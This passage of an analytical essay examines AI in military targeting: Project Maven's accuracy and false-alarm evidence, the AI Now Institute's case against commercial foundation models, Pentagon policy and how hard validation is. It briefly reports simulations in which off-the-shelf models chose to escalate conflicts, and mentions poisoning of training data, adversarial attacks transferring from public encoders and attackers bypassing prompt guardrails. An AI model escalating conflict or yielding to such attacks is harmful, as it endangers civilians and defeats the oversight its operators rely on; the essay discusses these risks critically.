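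The training objective had a large effect on false alarms. The second and third aircraft detectors are both U-Nets, but for the third, Bue and colleagues added a term that takes the highest pixel score in a tile as the probability that the tile holds a plume, so one confident pixel in an empty tile counts as an error. This raised precision from 0.18 to 0.49 and lowered recall by 11 points.

Bue and colleagues also tried networks pretrained on photographs, but networks trained from random weights consistently did better. They give no scores for this comparison and tested no satellite foundation model, so it is only weak evidence for narrow models. Despite its narrow design, the aircraft model was also sensitive to new surroundings. It was trained on data from California and Texas, and its precision fell sharply over the forests of Pennsylvania.

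### What is publicly known about Maven

In military image analysis, targets are rare and a false alarm can kill someone. The best-documented case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Its main product is Maven Smart System, a software platform built by the data company Palantir. More than 100,000 personnel now use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

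*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two kinds of AI in the platform. Computer-vision models, often trained or fine-tuned for specific tasks, find objects in satellite images and drone video and mark them with yellow boxes. A user can check a detection, compare the available weapons and order a strike. Large language models, which are general models, answer questions about documents and can search thousands of detections for patterns. Until 2026 the language model was Anthropic's Claude.

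Maven's narrow and general models do different jobs rather than compete, but errors can pass from one to the other. If most detections in an area are false, a language model that looks for patterns in them is working mainly from errors.

Public accuracy figures for Maven are few and mostly old. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials, which began in December 2017. The most widely quoted figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg story, which reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarises the same story, including a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank and soldiers confirmed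 the target before passing it to a rocket launcher.

*Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models that succeeded about 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines. In Ukraine, the software struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, and the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

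None of these figures includes a false-alarm rate, so they can't show what share of Maven's alarms are right. They also describe older models, and current ones may be much better. Officials' more recent claims are mostly about speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that one unit's time from sensing a target to engaging it had fallen from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS cites an assessment in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but measures of speed or staffing can't establish that rigour is preserved.

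A correct detection can also lead to a wrongful death. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Manson's book and the survivor's account. A more accurate vehicle detector would have made the same correct detection, without establishing whether the people inside were combatants.

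Shabibi also examined US strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017 and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so the analysis can't show that Maven caused the increase in harm. But it does weaken the claim that such systems have been shown to make strikes more precise.

### The AI Now Institute's argument

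In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) make the best-known case against using commercial foundation models in targeting. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, and Whittaker heads the messaging service Signal. They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models. They also want governments to assess whether foundation models built only for military use are feasible, more accurate and better at protecting secrets, so they are not simply recommending narrow models.

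Their argument has four main premises. Commercial models contain personal data that an adversary could extract and use for surveillance or targeting. Commercial models also give attackers more ways in. Nobody can fully trace the data and labour behind them, although military and safety-critical systems normally require this. Finally, models built for one military purpose are more effective for that purpose.

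The last premise has the least support in the paper. It appears in one sentence with two citations, one of them to a magazine article about Apple's and Microsoft's small language models, which are not military systems. The evidence from radar and satellite images is mixed. Small networks beat an unadapted DINOv2 at finding tiny infrared targets, while a fully fine-tuned radar encoder outscored a narrow vehicle classifier under most test conditions.

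Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data. This claim is too broad, since general models can name some vehicles without any task-specific training. Narrow models also struggle outside their training data. Maven's image models lost more than half their accuracy between Afghanistan and the Philippines. The paper's main examples of harm, the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender, were not foundation models, as Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge. Those cases support caution about using any kind of AI model in targeting.

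The security premise has better support, since attacks designed on public encoders have worked against systems built on them. Khlaaf and colleagues add that attackers can plant examples in web-scale training data. A smaller, purpose-built dataset should be easier to inspect, though it could still contain planted examples. Khlaaf and colleagues also claim that attacks can always transfer across all foundation models, but the image experiments don't fully support this, because full fine-tuning reduced transfer. Narrow models also failed almost completely against attackers who had the models' weights.

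Traceability is the strongest of the four premises for image models. A team that labels 10,000 vehicle images can record who labelled each one and where it came from, which nobody can do for the web images used to train DINOv3. However, many small detectors also start from weights pretrained on web photographs, so a buyer who wants full traceability would have to rule out those detectors too.

The personal-data premise matters most for language models and systems that track people, and has little bearing on whether an encoder can distinguish one tank from another in a satellite image.

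### Replies to the argument

Supporters of general models mostly respond to concerns by citing the models' benefits. According to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024), the companies say that large networks trained on vast amounts of data could give armed forces new capabilities. An NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. Other advocates argue that AI will make decisions more precise and so reduce civilian and friendly-fire casualties, according to an extract from Manson's book in Breaking Defense (2026). Faster targeting doesn't address the concerns about security or traceability, and the public accuracy figures are too limited to support the claim about precision.

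Whitworth's argument about combining sources is more relevant to false alarms. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, he estimated that an object of interest fills about 0.02% of a satellite's field of view, while a face fills about 80% of an airport passport camera's view. He therefore wants several overlapping sources to support each identification. NGA was also testing models that connect images with text.

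A second source can remove most false alarms, as the reviewer does in the opening example, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A radar image and a photograph of the same field may fail for different reasons. A written report based on the original detection adds no new evidence, even if a language model presents it as a second source.

A third reply is that users can control the errors. Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that some Pentagon staff add instructions to their prompts, such as to check that the model isn't escalating a conflict. People there claimed this works rather well, but Manson thinks the claim needs continual testing. Khlaaf and colleagues point to simulations in which off-the-shelf models often chose to escalate, and argue that attackers can bypass such guardrails. Neither side's evidence shows how often the prompts fail in real use.

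Some officials share the AI Now Institute's doubts. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial language models had inherent security vulnerabilities and did not recommend using them in operations. That statement predates Maven's current use of language models.

### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify the software, test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt, and test again after significant changes. Most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

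Much of this may not apply to a system like Maven Smart System, where a person chooses the target and orders the strike, so the senior review would generally not be required. The directive covers weapon systems, and software that only recommends targets doesn't clearly count as one. A reviewer's decision still counts as human judgment even if it confirms a false alarm.

NGA runs a separate accreditation scheme for AI models that analyse imagery. It uses formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a short document that describes a model and its tests. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency invited companies that year to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day process.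 Neither article covers the language models in Maven Smart System.

CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested the platform in exercises that started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Exercises like these show whether soldiers can use the whole system, but they are a weaker test of how it handles deception or unfamiliar ground, because the organisers choose the targets and the site. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to find AI errors systematically and to predict their effects in combat.

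### Testing a fixed task and an open-ended one

Khlaaf and colleagues favour testing a system against a narrow, falsifiable claim, as safety engineers traditionally do. For a vehicle detector, the claim might be that it finds 90% of a certain type of tank in daylight desert images, with fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 empty tiles.

Testing even that claim takes a lot of data. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent empty tiles is $(1-f)^n$, or roughly $e^{-fn}$. This falls to 5% when $fn$ is about 3, so

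$$n \approx \frac{3}{f} = \frac{3}{0.00001} = 300{,}000$$

The detector must process about 300,000 empty tiles without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false alarm rate is below one in 100,000 tiles. The number needed is higher in practice because neighbouring tiles resemble each other. Finding 29 out of 29 tanks would show, with the same confidence, that it detects at least 90% of them. The test covers only daylight desert images, so snow, forest or another sensor would each need a separate test.

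Simulated data can't easily fill the gap. Bue and colleagues trained networks on simulated methane plumes placed on real backgrounds. The networks reached an F1 of 1.00 on other simulated plumes but only 0.38 to 0.52 on real ones.

Testers can't list every possible input to a model that answers any question. Operators can word the same request in many ways, and someone has to judge each free-text answer. Each new version needs its own tests, because results for one model don't carry over to the next. The Pentagon faces this problem now that it plans to replace Claude in its systems.

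Validation is hard because of open-ended use, not broad pretraining. If a developer attaches a classifier with ten fixed outputs to DINOv3, anyone can test the result like a small network, against the same claim and with the same number of tiles. WorldCereal's developers did this when they scored Presto on the same points as their narrow model. But if nobody can search a broadly pretrained encoder's training data, nobody can rule out that it contained some of the test images.

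### Licences, documentation and running costs

A model also has to stay available, and someone has to be able to run it. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026), two raters scored 89 models, mostly for satellite data, on seven aspects of usability, including access, documentation, support and offline use. Nearly a third of the models came with no user support beyond the source code. Most had released code, but almost none had materials archived for permanent access.

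Keeping a model's weights available matters for testing as well as for science, because an agency that accredits one needs the same weights later to repeat a test or investigate an accident.

Licence terms can be a problem even when a model works. In 2026, according to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. A senior official said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and couldn't easily switch, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. A narrow model that an agency owns can't be withdrawn this way, but the agency has to maintain it.

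Young and colleagues also surveyed 11 conservation and environmental researchers before designing their ratings. Four said the main barrier to customising a model was preparing their own data, three said training time and one said computing cost. Of the ten who said what would most help them trust a model's output, five chose seeing where the model was confident and where it was unsure, and three chose high benchmark accuracy. The sample is tiny and included nobody who was choosing military targets.

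Computing requirements may matter more to people with less equipment, such as WorldCereal's users or the operators of a small drone. Checking alarms can be an even larger burden. At one minute per alarm, a reviewer using the model in the opening example would spend about 17 hours per million tiles, nearly all of it on empty ground.
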